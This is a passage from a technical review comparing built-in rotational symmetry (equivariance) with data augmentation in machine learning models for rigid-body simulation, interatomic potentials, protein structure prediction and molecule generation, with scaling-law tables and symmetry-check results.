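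### Why augmentation closes one gap and not the other

Augmentation adds variety to the training data, which the plain transformer lacks when it has only 400 scenes. Over thousands of passes, it trains on thousands of different versions of each scene. When it has 200 billion tokens, it already trains on a new scene at every step, so rotating a scene only replaces one new scene with another. The loss then depends on how much the network learns from a given amount of computation, which augmentation doesn't change.

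It is less clear why the equivariant network learns more from the same computation. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that it starts from a smaller set of functions and so needs fewer steps to narrow them down to the right one. The plain transformer's final predictions might also be inconsistent across rotations, but this probably explains little of the gap. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) found that three very different unconstrained models learned the symmetry early in training. The remaining inconsistency accounted for less than 5% of their final loss, while the plain transformer's loss here is about twice the equivariant network's.

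The advantage may also come partly from the multivectors, which suit rigid motion whether or not the layers are equivariant. A transformer with multivectors but without the equivariance constraint would separate the two effects, and Brehmer and colleagues did not train one. Their 2023 paper has a related comparison on predicting the motion of planets around a star. A network that used geometric algebra without being equivariant did clearly worse than the Geometric Algebra Transformer, but it was a graph network, so the constraint wasn't the only difference.

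### Operations are not hours

The equivariant network's lead is measured in nominal operations, but according to Brehmer and colleagues, two models with the same nominal count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten. Their equivariant network uses many small operations, which leave a graphics card partly idle. If it took ten times as long per operation, that would cancel most of its advantage at $10^{18}$ operations and all of it at $10^{19}$.

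The formula $C = \xi ND$ also leaves out the operations attention uses to compare each face with thousands of others. These are negligible when a network is very large relative to its input, but these networks are small. A rough count from the layer sizes suggests that attention in a plain transformer with a million parameters takes several times as many operations as the formula includes.

Better software can reduce the difference in training time. In *Virtues and Vices of Equivariant Transformers*, Favaro, Plehn and colleagues (2026) optimised several networks that identify what produced a jet, a spray of particles in a collider. L-GATr adapts the Geometric Algebra Transformer to the symmetries of special relativity, and L-GATr-slim replaces its multivectors with simpler vectors.

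| Network | Accuracy | Operations per jet | Training time before | Training time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 85.5% | 210 million | 15 hours | 9 hours |
| L-GATr, with zeros | 86.5% | 1,999 million | 166 hours | 57 hours |
| L-GATr, mostly without zeros | 86.5% | 352 million | 166 hours | 63 hours |
| L-GATr-slim | 86.6% | 329 million | 27 hours | 16 hours |

Skipping the multiplications by zero removed over 80% of L-GATr's operations but made training slightly slower, because graphics cards are very efficient at ordinary matrix multiplication. The slim version was as accurate as the full one and took less than twice as long to train as the plain transformer. Equivariance therefore doesn't have to require ten times as much computation per parameter. *Flopping for FLOPs* makes the same point about image networks and recommends reporting parameters, operations and speed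 together.

On two of their three datasets, Favaro and colleagues found that L-GATr-slim was the best choice on an ordinary processor if each prediction could take more than about a millisecond, and that the plain transformer was better below that limit. On the third dataset, the most useful inputs were measurements of particle tracks that the networks treated as plain numbers, and equivariance made almost no difference.

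Elsewhere, comparisons have had mixed results. *Explicit or Implicit?* (2026) found that L-GATr needed about ten times as many operations per prediction as OmniLearn, another network for particle physics, yet ran three times faster, apparently because of differences in the underlying software. In turbulence modelling, *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) found that an ordinary convolutional network had a lower loss than an equivariant one when both took the same time per prediction.

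### Scenes from outside the simulator's range

Brehmer and colleagues took their 1,000 test trajectories from the same simulator and settings as the training data, so neither experiment measures performance under distribution shift. In the planet experiment, which does, they moved the whole planetary system to a different place. The errors of the equivariant networks did not rise, as their architecture guarantees, while the other networks failed. Equivariance gives no such guarantee for systems with more planets than in training, and on these the plain transformer was among the networks that performed best, along with the Geometric Algebra Transformer and another equivariant transformer.

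Unfamiliar shapes are another shift that symmetry doesn't cover, since rotating an object doesn't change its shape. *RigidFormer* (2026) tested this with a specialised transformer that keeps objects rigid and ignores the order in which they are listed, but has no built-in rotational symmetry. After training on MOVi-B, the model had an average position error over 50 predicted frames of 3.0 cm on MOVi-B scenes and 8.6 cm on scenes with scanned everyday objects. The error of HopNet, an earlier specialised simulator, rose from 4.7 to 10.5 cm.

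These errors accumulate because each prediction is fed back into the model. On MOVi-B, RigidFormer's error grew from 3.0 cm at 50 frames to 10.8 cm at 100. Brehmer and colleagues scored only the next frame, and a model with half the loss on one frame might have a larger or smaller advantage over 100 frames.

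## Forces between atoms

Simulations of molecules and materials also feed each prediction into the next step. The program computes the force on every atom, moves the atoms slightly and repeats. An interatomic potential is a function that gives the energy $E$ of an arrangement of atoms from their positions and chemical elements. The force on atom $i$, at position $r_i$, points in the direction in which the energy falls fastest:

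$$f_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial r_i}.$$

Density functional theory (DFT), a standard quantum-mechanical method, calculates energies and forces accurately, but its computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of atoms. Learned potentials are trained on DFT results and reproduce them much faster.

### Properties of the true potential

The true energy stays the same when all the atoms move, rotate or reflect together, or when two atoms of the same element swap places. The forces rotate and reflect with the atoms.

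Rotation equivariance does not guarantee energy conservation. The true forces are derivatives of a single energy, so moving the atoms around any closed path takes no net work. Some learned potentials output the forces directly instead of differentiating an energy. This makes them two to three times as fast, but their forces need not conserve energy. Suppose a predictor for an atom in a plane returns the force $(-cy, cx)$ at position $(x,y)$, with $c > 0$. This predictor is rotation equivariant, because rotating the atom's position about the origin rotates the force by the same angle. But the force always pushes the atom anticlockwise, so the atom gains an energy of $2\pi c r^2$ each time it follows the force around a circle of radius $r$ centred on the origin, even though it returns to its starting point.

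One can test for this without following a path by using the matrix of derivatives $\partial f_a/\partial r_b$, which describes how each force component responds to each coordinate. If the forces come from an energy, the matrix is symmetric. In the example, the two off-diagonal entries are $-c$ and $c$.

### How many copies augmentation would need

*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many altered copies of a structure a model would need in order to learn each property. It assumes that the energy changes substantially when an atom moves by about 0.1 Å (one ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre).

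| Property | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Translation | infinitely many, or about a million for a repeating cell 10 Å wide |
| Permutation of 30 neighbours | $30! \approx 2.7\times10^{32}$ |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Reflection through a point | 2 |
| Energy conservation | no simple scheme |

The figure for rotations comes from dividing a sphere of radius 4 Å into patches of 0.1 × 0.1 Å, which gives $4\pi\times4^2/0.1^2\approx 20{,}000$. This counts only the directions in which one distant atom can lie. The other atoms can also turn about the line to that atom, and including these turns at the same spacing would raise the count to about five million. Models can still learn rotations, because a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms at many angles. They cannot learn permutations, and almost all current potentials build in both permutation and translation symmetry. The unconstrained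 models in this section also build in these two symmetries, but not rotational symmetry.

For predicted forces to conserve energy in a 30-atom structure, 4,005 pairs of entries must match in the 90 × 90 matrix of their derivatives. Bigi and colleagues know of no simple way to teach this with altered copies of the training data unless the data include second derivatives of the energy.

Kwak and Jo (2026), in *Hessian-Informed Conformation Augmentation for Potential Energy Surface Curvature*, use exactly this information. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy, and some recent datasets include it. For a small displacement $\delta$ of the atoms, they calculate new labels without running DFT again:

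$$E(r+\delta)\approx E(r)-f^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta, \qquad f(r+\delta)\approx f(r)-H\delta .$$

These new forces are exactly the derivatives of the new energies, so the copies around each structure are examples of forces that conserve energy. Kwak and Jo trained a network that predicts forces directly on small molecules in the middle of reactions. The copies lowered its force error by 3–13% and improved all four of their measures of curvature, including the asymmetry of the derivative matrix. On molecules at rest the results were mixed, and the copies increased force error in two of four environments. Unlike differentiating a predicted energy, training on the copies encourages energy conservation but does not guarantee it.

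### A scaling study that favours equivariance

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared four networks on 34 million neutral molecules, which contain about 920 million atoms in total. In all four, each atom repeatedly combines information from its neighbours. The networks differ in how they describe the geometry:

- The unconstrained network receives the arrow from one atom to the other as three plain numbers.
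- A version of EGNN keeps a set of arrows for each atom that rotate with the molecule.
- GemNet-OC uses distances and angles among up to four atoms, which rotation does not change.
- eSEN uses spherical tensors, which can describe finer directional patterns than arrows can.

Each network trained on every molecule once. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fitted the lowest loss at each compute budget as $L = F\,C^{-\gamma}$, where $C$ is the computation in units of $10^{15}$ operations. The table gives the exponents and the fitted losses at two budgets. Judging by the network sizes and the amount of data, both budgets are within the range of the experiments.

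| Network | Compute exponent $\gamma$ | Loss at $2\times10^{16}$ operations | Loss at $2\times10^{17}$ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.142 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| EGNN | 0.173 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| GemNet-OC | 0.255 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| eSEN | 0.403 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

The ratio between the unconstrained network's loss and eSEN's is

$$\frac{0.928\,C^{-0.142}}{0.703\,C^{-0.403}} = 1.32\,C^{0.261},$$

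which is 2.9 at the smaller budget and 5.3 at the larger one. Taken literally, the fit says that the unconstrained network would need about 1,700 times as much computation to match eSEN's loss at the smaller budget, but that is far beyond anything Ngo and Ravanbakhsh ran.

Measuring training time on identical hardware put the exponents in the same order. On a more varied set of four million structures, including metal complexes and biomolecules, eSEN's exponent was still much larger than the unconstrained network's.

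These results are strong evidence for eSEN but weaker evidence for symmetry itself. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all enforce rotational symmetry, yet their exponents range from 0.17 to 0.40, and EGNN's is only 0.03 higher than the unconstrained network's. Making eSEN's tensors more detailed also increased its exponent without changing its symmetry. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from richer descriptions of geometry. Those descriptions are hard to separate completely from symmetry, because spherical tensors come from the theory of rotations and would be an odd choice for a network that ignored it.

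### Augmentation and a symmetry penalty

To test augmentation, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on 1% of the molecules, repeated 100 times. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network eventually overfitted and its loss stopped following the power law. Random rotations restored the original law, with an exponent of about 0.14. eSEN also kept its exponent, so the gap between the two networks continued to widen. As with colliding objects, augmentation made up for a lack of data but did not make the network learn more from the same amount of computation.

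They also tried a symmetry penalty, an extra term in the loss that discourages a network from breaking the symmetry. Theirs uses five random rotations $g_i$ of each molecule:

$$\ell\bigl(f(x),y\bigr)+\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}\ell\bigl(f(g_i x),\,g_i y\bigr).$$

Since the penalty compares each rotated prediction with the rotated label, it is augmentation with the original molecule added. It needs six predictions per molecule instead of one, and it did not change the compute exponent. With a fixed compute budget, the sixfold increase makes the loss about $6^{0.142}\approx1.29$ times as high. The experiment doesn't show how well a penalty on disagreement between predictions, like the one in AugMix, would work. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried a penalty based on infinitesimal rotations, but training was unstable.

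Test-time averaging lowered the unconstrained network's loss only slightly, so most of its error must have been the same at every angle. Averaging over more than about 32 rotations did not help further.

### Why the exponents differ from those for colliding objects

Brehmer and colleagues found nearly equal compute exponents for their plain and equivariant transformers. The difference between the two studies comes from network size. The parameter exponent $\alpha$ describes how fast the loss falls as the network grows, and the data exponent $\beta$ how fast it falls with more training data. When a developer divides the computation optimally between them, the compute exponent is

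$$\gamma=\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

| Task and network | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colliding objects, plain | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Colliding objects, equivariant | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Atoms, unconstrained | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Atoms, EGNN | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Atoms, GemNet-OC | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Atoms, eSEN | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.39 |

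In both studies, equivariant networks benefited more from extra data. For colliding objects, the equivariant network benefited less from extra parameters, which cancelled this advantage. For atoms, eSEN also benefited more from extra parameters.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out that the tasks are not directly comparable. Their eSEN networks also had only 0.4 to 3.7 million parameters, while the unconstrained networks had 0.2 to 79 million. An exponent fitted over a ninefold range of sizes may not hold for much larger networks.

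### PET, a large model without rotational symmetry

PET has no built-in rotational symmetry, but at a much larger scale it performed as well as the best equivariant models. It represents an atom's surroundings by the vectors to its neighbours and processes them with a transformer, using one token per vector. Bigi and colleagues trained a version with 730 million parameters on three large collections of materials, with random rotations and reflections as augmentation. An eSEN model for the same collections has 30 million parameters. Many of PET's parameters add little computation because they process atoms rather than pairs of neighbours, and a structure typically has 30–50 times as many pairs as atoms.

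The Matbench Discovery benchmark tests how well a model can pick out stable crystals from a long list of candidates. The table compares PET with four other leading open models as of June 2026. The F1 score penalises both missed stable crystals and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The last two columns give errors in predicted heat conduction and in the final positions of the atoms, so lower is better.

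| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Heat conduction error | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET | 97.7% | 0.924 | 0.119 | 0.060 |
| eSEN | 97.7% | 0.925 | 0.170 | 0.061 |
| MatRIS | 97.6% | 0.921 | 0.218 | 0.060 |
| NequIP | 97.1% | 0.906 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| SevenNet | 97.1% | 0.906 | 0.192 | 0.062 |

PET's scores use test-time averaging over a grid of rotations. Without it, accuracy falls only to 97.5% and the heat conduction error doesn't change, but the position error rises to 0.070, the highest of the five.

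PET's training took more passes through the data than that of comparable models. It began with ten passes through the largest collection using directly predicted forces, continued with five using forces derived from the energy, and ended with one that added the other two collections. Starting with direct forces saves computation, and the finished model still conserves energy because its forces are derivatives of the energy.

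Bigi and colleagues also trained a PET model with 190 million parameters on SPICE, a collection of drug-like molecules and protein fragments. They trained it for 300 passes through the data, three times as many as eSEN, but estimate that the total computation was about the same because each pass took less. PET had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven categories of molecule and lower force errors in five. eSEN had lower force errors in the other two, water and amino acids in water. In speed tests on structures of various sizes, they found that PET offered an excellent compromise between speed and accuracy compared with eSEN and MACE, another equivariant model.

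A model may need the extra passes only once. When Bigi and colleagues adapted a trained PET model to a dataset less than a thousandth the size of its original training set, 30 passes were nearly enough. Training from scratch took at least 700 passes and gave errors twice as high. They suggest that the pretrained model had already learned the symmetry.

### TransIP

TransIP, from Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, learns rotational symmetry through its internal features. It is a standard transformer with one token per atom, and it derives forces from the energy. Let $h(x)$ be the features that it computes for a molecule $x$. If the features respond to rotation in an orderly way, it should be possible to predict the features of the rotated molecule from those of the original. A small additional network $T$ learns to do this,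 and training penalises its errors:

$$\bigl\lVert h(gx)-T\bigl(g,h(x)\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

This differs from Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's penalty because it compares two sets of features and needs no labels.

Elhag and colleagues compared TransIP with the same transformer trained on randomly rotated molecules. After five passes through a million molecules, the smallest TransIP model had a force error of 255 meV/Å, compared with 600 for the transformer trained with augmentation. With four million molecules, the gap narrowed to 147 versus 180, and the energy errors were almost equal.

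The comparison looks far worse for augmentation in larger networks. With 302 million parameters, TransIP had a force error of 58, while the augmented transformer had an error of 485, much higher than its smallest version. But PET, with more than twice as many parameters, learned well from augmentation. The augmented transformers probably needed longer training or different settings, so their results are weak evidence of the limits of augmentation.

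TransIP is fast but less accurate than the best equivariant models. After 80 passes, the largest version had a force error of 14.7 meV/Å, compared with 6.8 for a medium-sized eSEN model. It processed about 25,000 atoms per second, while a small eSEN model with a force error of 11–13 processed about 15,000. The smallest TransIP reached 160,000, with a force error of 32. For these longer runs, Elhag and colleagues also added the distances between atoms to the inputs. These do not change under rotation, so the network did not have to learn the symmetry entirely from scratch.

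### Why the scaling study and PET point in different directions

PET, an unconstrained potential, did not fall further behind eSEN as both grew, although it should have if Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's exponents held for all models and budgets. Several explanations are possible, and they could all be true.

The exponent of 0.14 comes from one simple network, and other unconstrained networks may do better. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used only five layers in that network because adding more made it worse. PET also has five rounds of exchange between atoms, but each round contains a three-layer transformer that can compare many neighbours at once. If rich descriptions of geometry explain most of eSEN's advantage, a transformer may be able to learn similar descriptions without a constraint.

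The studies also held different things fixed. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh gave every network the same amount of computation and new molecules at every step. Bigi and colleagues compared finished models with very different sizes and numbers of passes. A developer choosing a potential can reasonably prefer the second comparison, but it doesn't show which architecture learns more from a given amount of computation.

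Matbench Discovery also may not show real differences between the top models, since their scores on it are so close. That can't be the whole explanation, because PET also had lower errors than eSEN on most of SPICE. Training both models on the same data with equal budgets, at several budget sizes, would be a much better test.

### Symmetry checks on 64 potentials

PET's average errors are low, but its rotational symmetry is far from exact. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, October 2026) reports 14 checks on 64 pretrained potentials. The checks need no DFT calculations, because they test properties that every true potential has. They are measurements on particular structures rather than proofs, despite the word "certification" in the title.

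For the rotation check, Hänseroth and Dreßler take a cluster of 13 atoms and rotate it in eight random ways. They then average the change in energy, $d_E$, and the mismatch between the new forces and the rotated old ones, $d_F$. The score is

$$S=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_E}{1\ \text{meV}}-\frac{d_F}{1\ \text{meV/Å}}\right),$$

averaged over clusters of ten elements. The table gives this score together with two others, one for reflection symmetry and one for whether the forces match the slope of the energy as a bond stretches. In all three columns, 1 is perfect.

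| Model | Rotation | Reflection | Forces match energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MPA-0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| NequIP-OAM-L | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| eSEN-30M-OAM | 0.919 | 0.148 | 0.990 |
| PET-OAM-XL | 0.000 | 0.301 | 0.997 |
| Orb-v3, forces from energy | 0.000 | 0.422 | 0.823 |
| Orb-v3, direct forces | 0.000 | 0.079 | 0.208 |

Orb is another family of potentials without built-in rotational symmetry. All of its versions scored zero on rotation, as did both PET models, while every MACE model scored 1.000. The two Orb-v3 models differ mainly in how they produce forces, so comparing them shows the benefit of computing forces by differentiating an energy. eSEN's low reflection score illustrates that a constrained model guarantees only the symmetries its designers chose. Averaging its predictions for a structure and its mirror image would fix this but double the computation.

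The rotation check is extremely strict. A total discrepancy of 1 in the units above gives a score of 0.37, and anything above about 8 appears as 0.000, so discrepancies of 10 and 1,000 look the same. A preliminary version of PET had average force errors of 13–21 meV/Å against DFT, even on crystals similar to its training data. PET's forces could therefore vary with orientation by less than their ordinary error and still score zero. The check also used a free-standing cluster of 13 atoms, which is quite unlike the repeating crystals PET was trained on, and PET's symmetry may be better on those crystals.

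Numerical precision also affects the scores. Only 14 models, all from the MACE and DPA families, can calculate with double precision, and rounding errors lower the other 50 models' scores on the strictest checks. The effect on the rotation score must be small, because the NequIP models use single precision and still score 0.997. PET's and Orb's scores of zero therefore reflect real differences in their predictions between orientations.

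Hänseroth and Dreßler recommend adding rotated copies to the training data. Bigi and colleagues had already done this for PET, so adding them is evidently not enough to pass the check.

### When a small asymmetry matters

A tiny error can completely change the result for titanium. To find a stable arrangement, a program moves the atoms and adjusts the shape of the repeating cell until the forces and stresses vanish. Titanium's stable form is hexagonal at low temperature. In its body-centred cubic form, which is stable only when hot, the atoms sit at the corners and centres of cubes. Symmetry makes the forces on them exactly zero and the stress equal in all directions, but at low temperature this balance is unstable and a slight disturbance can upset it.

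An exactly equivariant model keeps this balance, so the program stops there. PET predicts slightly different stresses along different axes. Bigi and colleagues found that this difference was enough to distort the cubic cell into another arrangement, close to face-centred cubic. Someone looking for stable materials may want to leave an unstable one, but the change would ruin a calculation about the body-centred form itself.

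Rotation averaging made PET's stresses more even but only delayed the collapse. Suppose a small distortion grows by 10% at each step. Making the initial distortion 100 times smaller then delays the collapse by $\ln 100/\ln 1.1\approx 48$ steps, and only an initial distortion of exactly zero prevents it. Projection achieves this by removing every part of the predicted force and stress that would break the crystal's symmetry, and it kept the cubic form intact. Projection requires knowing which symmetry to preserve, which is easy for a known crystal but may not be for a new one.

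The hexagonal form is stable, so the same kind of error moved it only slightly, and the predicted vibrations hardly changed.

Bigi and colleagues repeated the search for stable arrangements on 256,963 candidate crystals. In a software check that allowed deviations of 0.01 Å, 70% of the crystals kept their original symmetry. Allowing 0.1 Å raised this to 88%, so many of the departures were tiny. With direct forces, only 16% kept their symmetry at the stricter setting, but rotation averaging raised this to 77%.

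Such errors accumulate in long simulations. Evaluating the model at a new random orientation on every step turns them into noise that largely cancels, and this adds almost no computation. Random rotation does not make directly predicted forces conserve energy. A simulation can use direct forces for most steps and correct them at intervals with forces derived from an energy, which keeps much of the speed of direct prediction.

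### Unfamiliar chemistry

None of these repairs helps when the shift is chemical. The PET model in the table of symmetry checks was trained on materials, not on separate molecules or on reactions at surfaces. Bigi and colleagues tested a preliminary version on LAMBench, a set of tests that includes both. This version had the best overall score for molecules among 16 models, 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. GRACE-2L-OAM, an equivariant model trained on the same collections, scored 0.75.

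The order reversed for the energies of reactions on catalyst surfaces, where PET's average error was 4.2 electronvolts, the worst of the 16 models, compared with 0.7 for GRACE-2L-OAM. A few extreme errors may account for much of PET's high average, because its predictions of the energy barriers were accurate about as often as GRACE-2L-OAM's. The reference calculations for some of these tests also use different settings from the training data, so Bigi and colleagues advise against giving the exact figures much weight.

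Exact symmetry did not prevent a failure in Hänseroth and Dreßler's experiments either. They adapted a small MACE model to molybdenum disulfide with missing sulfur atoms, using 572 DFT calculations. Updating every weight, the simplest method, gave the lowest force error on held-out structures, 55 meV/Å. The adapted model still passed the rotation check perfectly. But in a simulation of a crystal of sulfur rings at room temperature, the crystal heated to nearly 2,000 K within 100 steps, and the simulation broke down at step 140. They trained another version on both the new data and some of the model's original, more varied data. Its held-out force error was higher, at 151 meV/Å, but it completed all 10,000 steps.

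## Protein structures and small molecules

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. A structure predictor takes the sequence of residues and returns a position for every atom. The sequence has no orientation, so rotational symmetry matters only once the predictor has provisional coordinates to improve. AlphaFold 2's architecture includes this symmetry at that stage, but AlphaFold 3's does not.

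### Local frames in AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe, has two main parts. The trunk compares the sequence with those of related proteins and builds a description of every pair of residues. The structure module turns that description into coordinates. It gives each residue $i$ its own frame, a rotation $R_i$ and a position $t_i$ that represent three of the residue's backbone atoms. A point $p$ in the residue's own coordinates then lies in space at

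$$T_i(p) = R_i\,p + t_i .$$

All the frames start at the same place with the same orientation, and the module improves them over several rounds. In each round, residues exchange information through invariant point attention. Each residue produces a few points in its own frame, and the influence of residue $j$ on residue $i$ depends partly on the distance between their points in space. Residue $i$ then receives a weighted average of the other residues' points, converted back into its own frame:

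$$o_i = T_i^{-1}\Bigl(\sum_j a_{ij}\,T_j(v_j)\Bigr), \qquad \sum_j a_{ij}=1 .$$

Rotating and shifting the whole protein by $g$ changes every $T_i$ to $gT_i$. The distances stay the same, so the weights $a_{ij}$ do too, and the $g$ inside the brackets cancels the $g^{-1}$ outside. The network therefore processes only invariant numbers. From these it computes a small movement $U_i$ for each residue, expressed in that residue's frame, and the new frame is $T_iU_i$. For the moved protein, the new frame is $gT_iU_i$, so the module is equivariant for any values of its parameters.

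The main training loss aligns the predicted and true structures on one residue's frame at a time and measures how far the predicted atoms are from their true positions. The loss doesn't depend on the protein's overall pose, so training on rotated copies would add nothing.

The constraint does not cover chemistry, so nothing forces neighbouring residues to stay connected. The network often breaks the chain while predicting a structure, which lets it adjust every part at once. An extra loss term discourages broken bonds, and a final adjustment with a physical force field repairs those that remain.

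AlphaFold 2 also used a kind of augmentation. Jumper and colleagues used an early version to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences, then drew 75% of the final model's training examples from these predictions. This improved its accuracy considerably.

### Random rotations in AlphaFold 3

Every amino acid has the same backbone atoms, so frames suit proteins well, but drug molecules have no such backbone. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) introduced AlphaFold 3 in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. It predicts how proteins, DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions fit together. A diffusion module replaces the structure module. During training, this module receives true coordinates with random noise added and learns to recover the originals. To predict a structure, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. It works on raw coordinates,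 without frames or equivariant layers.

Abramson and colleagues found that the architecture did not need the symmetry, so they omitted it to simplify the design. They had already seen that removing most of the structure module's complexity from AlphaFold 2 reduced accuracy only modestly.

The diffusion module learns the symmetry from randomly rotated and shifted copies. Each time the trunk processes a structure, the module trains on 48 versions of it in parallel, or 32 during fine-tuning. With 48 versions, a batch of 256 structures gives the module 12,288 examples. According to lecture slides from Princeton University (2026), each version has its own rotation, shift and noise, and the scheme is efficient because the diffusion module takes much less compute to run than the trunk. An equivariant module would probably need many noisy versions as well, so the rotations add almost no compute.

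*MegaFold* (La, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model of this type, with about 500 million parameters, takes 11 days to train on 128 graphics processors. It attributes most of the difficulty to attention over pairs of residues, whose computation and memory grow with the cube of the sequence length. AlphaFold 2 also took about 11 days to train, on 128 cores of a different kind of chip.

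The starting noise has no preferred direction, so the orientations of AlphaFold 3's inputs are spread as evenly in use as in training. The quality of its output might still depend slightly on the particular noise sample. *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, a post by chaitjo, argues that this matters little for generating structures, since two different outputs are both acceptable if they are physically plausible. He expects exact symmetry to remain more useful for simulation. In a reply included in the post, Erik Bekkers said that equivariant diffusion models scale better than unconstrained ones of the same size, but chaitjo prefers to compare models by computation or training time.

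Comparing AlphaFold 2 with AlphaFold 3 doesn't show whether data augmentation or architectural constraint generalises better. AlphaFold 3 predicts single proteins and protein complexes more accurately than an extended version of AlphaFold 2, but it also processes related sequences differently, was trained on newer data and covers many more kinds of molecules. Any of these changes could have raised or lowered its accuracy.

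### Generating molecules

Small molecules allow closer comparisons, though not always fair ones. In *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?*, Nowara, Rackers and colleagues (2025) represented drug-like molecules as blurred shapes on a three-dimensional grid and trained two convolutional networks to remove noise from them. VoxMol is an ordinary network with 111 million parameters, trained with random rotations. The equivariant network has only 0.5 million, because larger versions took too long to train. A pass through the training data took two hours for VoxMol and 90 minutes for the equivariant network, which therefore needed about 170 times as long per parameter. However, the equivariant network converged after fewer passes, so its training took about 210 hours, against 480 for VoxMol.

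Nowara and colleagues then had each network generate new molecules from a starting molecule, which they either rotated or left alone. A molecule counts as stable if each of its atoms forms the right number of bonds, and uniqueness is the share of generated molecules that are not repeats.

| Network | Parameters | Stable | Stable, rotated start | Unique | Unique, rotated start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
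| Equivariant | 0.5 million | 41% | 41% | 95% | 95% |
| VoxMol | 111 million | 72% | 71% | 57% | 57% |
| VoxMol, half the data | 111 million | 75% | 70% | 46% | 53% |
| VoxMol, medium | 28 million | 67% | 64% | 77% | 81% |
| VoxMol, small | 7 million | 53% | 49% | 90% | 92% |
| VoxMol, no rotations in training | 111 million | 66% | 61% | 75% | 83% |

VoxMol produced many more stable molecules than the equivariant network, but also many more duplicates. If duplicates are equally common among stable and unstable outputs, about 41% of VoxMol's molecules were both stable and distinct, compared with 39% for the equivariant network. Because the two networks differ 200-fold in size, the experiment provides little evidence about which approach is better in general. It does show that a large augmented network can generate almost equally well from any orientation.

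The smaller networks and the one trained on half the data were less consistent, even though they all trained on rotations. Nowara and colleagues also compared the chemical properties of molecules generated from rotated and unrotated starting points. On five of six properties, the network trained on half the data with random rotations was less consistent than the one trained on all the data without rotations.

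Single predictions were easier than generation. Even VoxMol networks trained on 1% of the data removed noise almost equally well at every angle. Generation applies the network repeatedly, so small inconsistencies have more chances to grow.

Nowara and colleagues also trained VoxMol to predict how far a molecule's shape is from a sphere. When the network learned this together with noise removal, the version trained without rotations had the lower error, 0.035 against 0.046. But its predictions for rotated versions of one molecule differed by 0.130 on average, compared with 0.019 for the augmented network. As with the objects in ModelNet40, anyone who needs to handle rotation would have chosen the wrong network based on a test that didn't measure its effect.

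### Conformers with and without the constraint

A conformer is one of the three-dimensional arrangements that a molecule with known bonds can take. *Sampling 3D Molecular Conformers with Diffusion Transformers* (Frank, Ripken and colleagues, 2025) generates conformers with three versions of a transformer, which are nearly equal in size and so allow a better-controlled comparison. The first receives each atom's absolute position and has no built-in symmetry under rotations or shifts. The second receives the displacement vectors between atoms, so shifting the molecule has no effect. The third is also equivariant to rotations.

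The table gives two average distances in ångströms. "Reference to generated" is the distance from each known conformer to the closest generated one, so it measures how much the model misses. "Generated to reference" measures how accurate its outputs are. The last column is the share of outputs within 0.5 Å (small molecules) or 0.75 Å (drug-like molecules) of a known conformer.

| Molecules | Built-in symmetry | Reference to generated | Generated to reference | Accurate outputs |
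|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | none | 0.073 | 0.085 | 95.4% |
| Small | shifts | 0.070 | 0.080 | 95.7% |
| Small | shifts and rotations | 0.068 | 0.089 | 93.4% |
| Drug-like | none | 0.432 | 0.470 | 77.8% |
| Drug-like | shifts and rotations | 0.415 | 0.491 | 76.4% |

The equivariant model missed slightly less, but its outputs were slightly less accurate on average. On small molecules, though, its median distance to a known conformer was 0.032 Å, compared with 0.037 Å for the model without symmetry. So it placed atoms more precisely when it succeeded but had more bad failures. Frank and colleagues trace the difference in precision to the end of generation, when the atoms are nearly in place and the models without rotational symmetry have a higher loss.

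Equivariance made training about 3.5 times slower and generation about 3 times slower. Even the smaller equivariant model for drug-like molecules needed more computation per training step than the larger unconstrained one. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can therefore train a bigger unconstrained model for longer, and the larger size clearly made that model's outputs more accurate.

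### How quickly networks learn rotations

If an unconstrained network learns rotational symmetry almost perfectly, using a constraint to remove the remaining inconsistency can reduce its error only slightly. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* measures this inconsistency on held-out molecules. It splits squared error into the same two parts as in the toy task and reports the second part, the spread of predictions around their orbit average, as a share of the total loss.

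| Network | Task | Share after the early drop | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EScAIP | forces on atoms | 0.1% | rises to 0.3%, ends at 0.006% |
| Proteína | generating protein backbones | at most about 2% | up to 6%, depending on the noise level |
| VoxMol | removing noise from molecules | about 2%, from 80% at the start | 5–10% after 50,000 steps |

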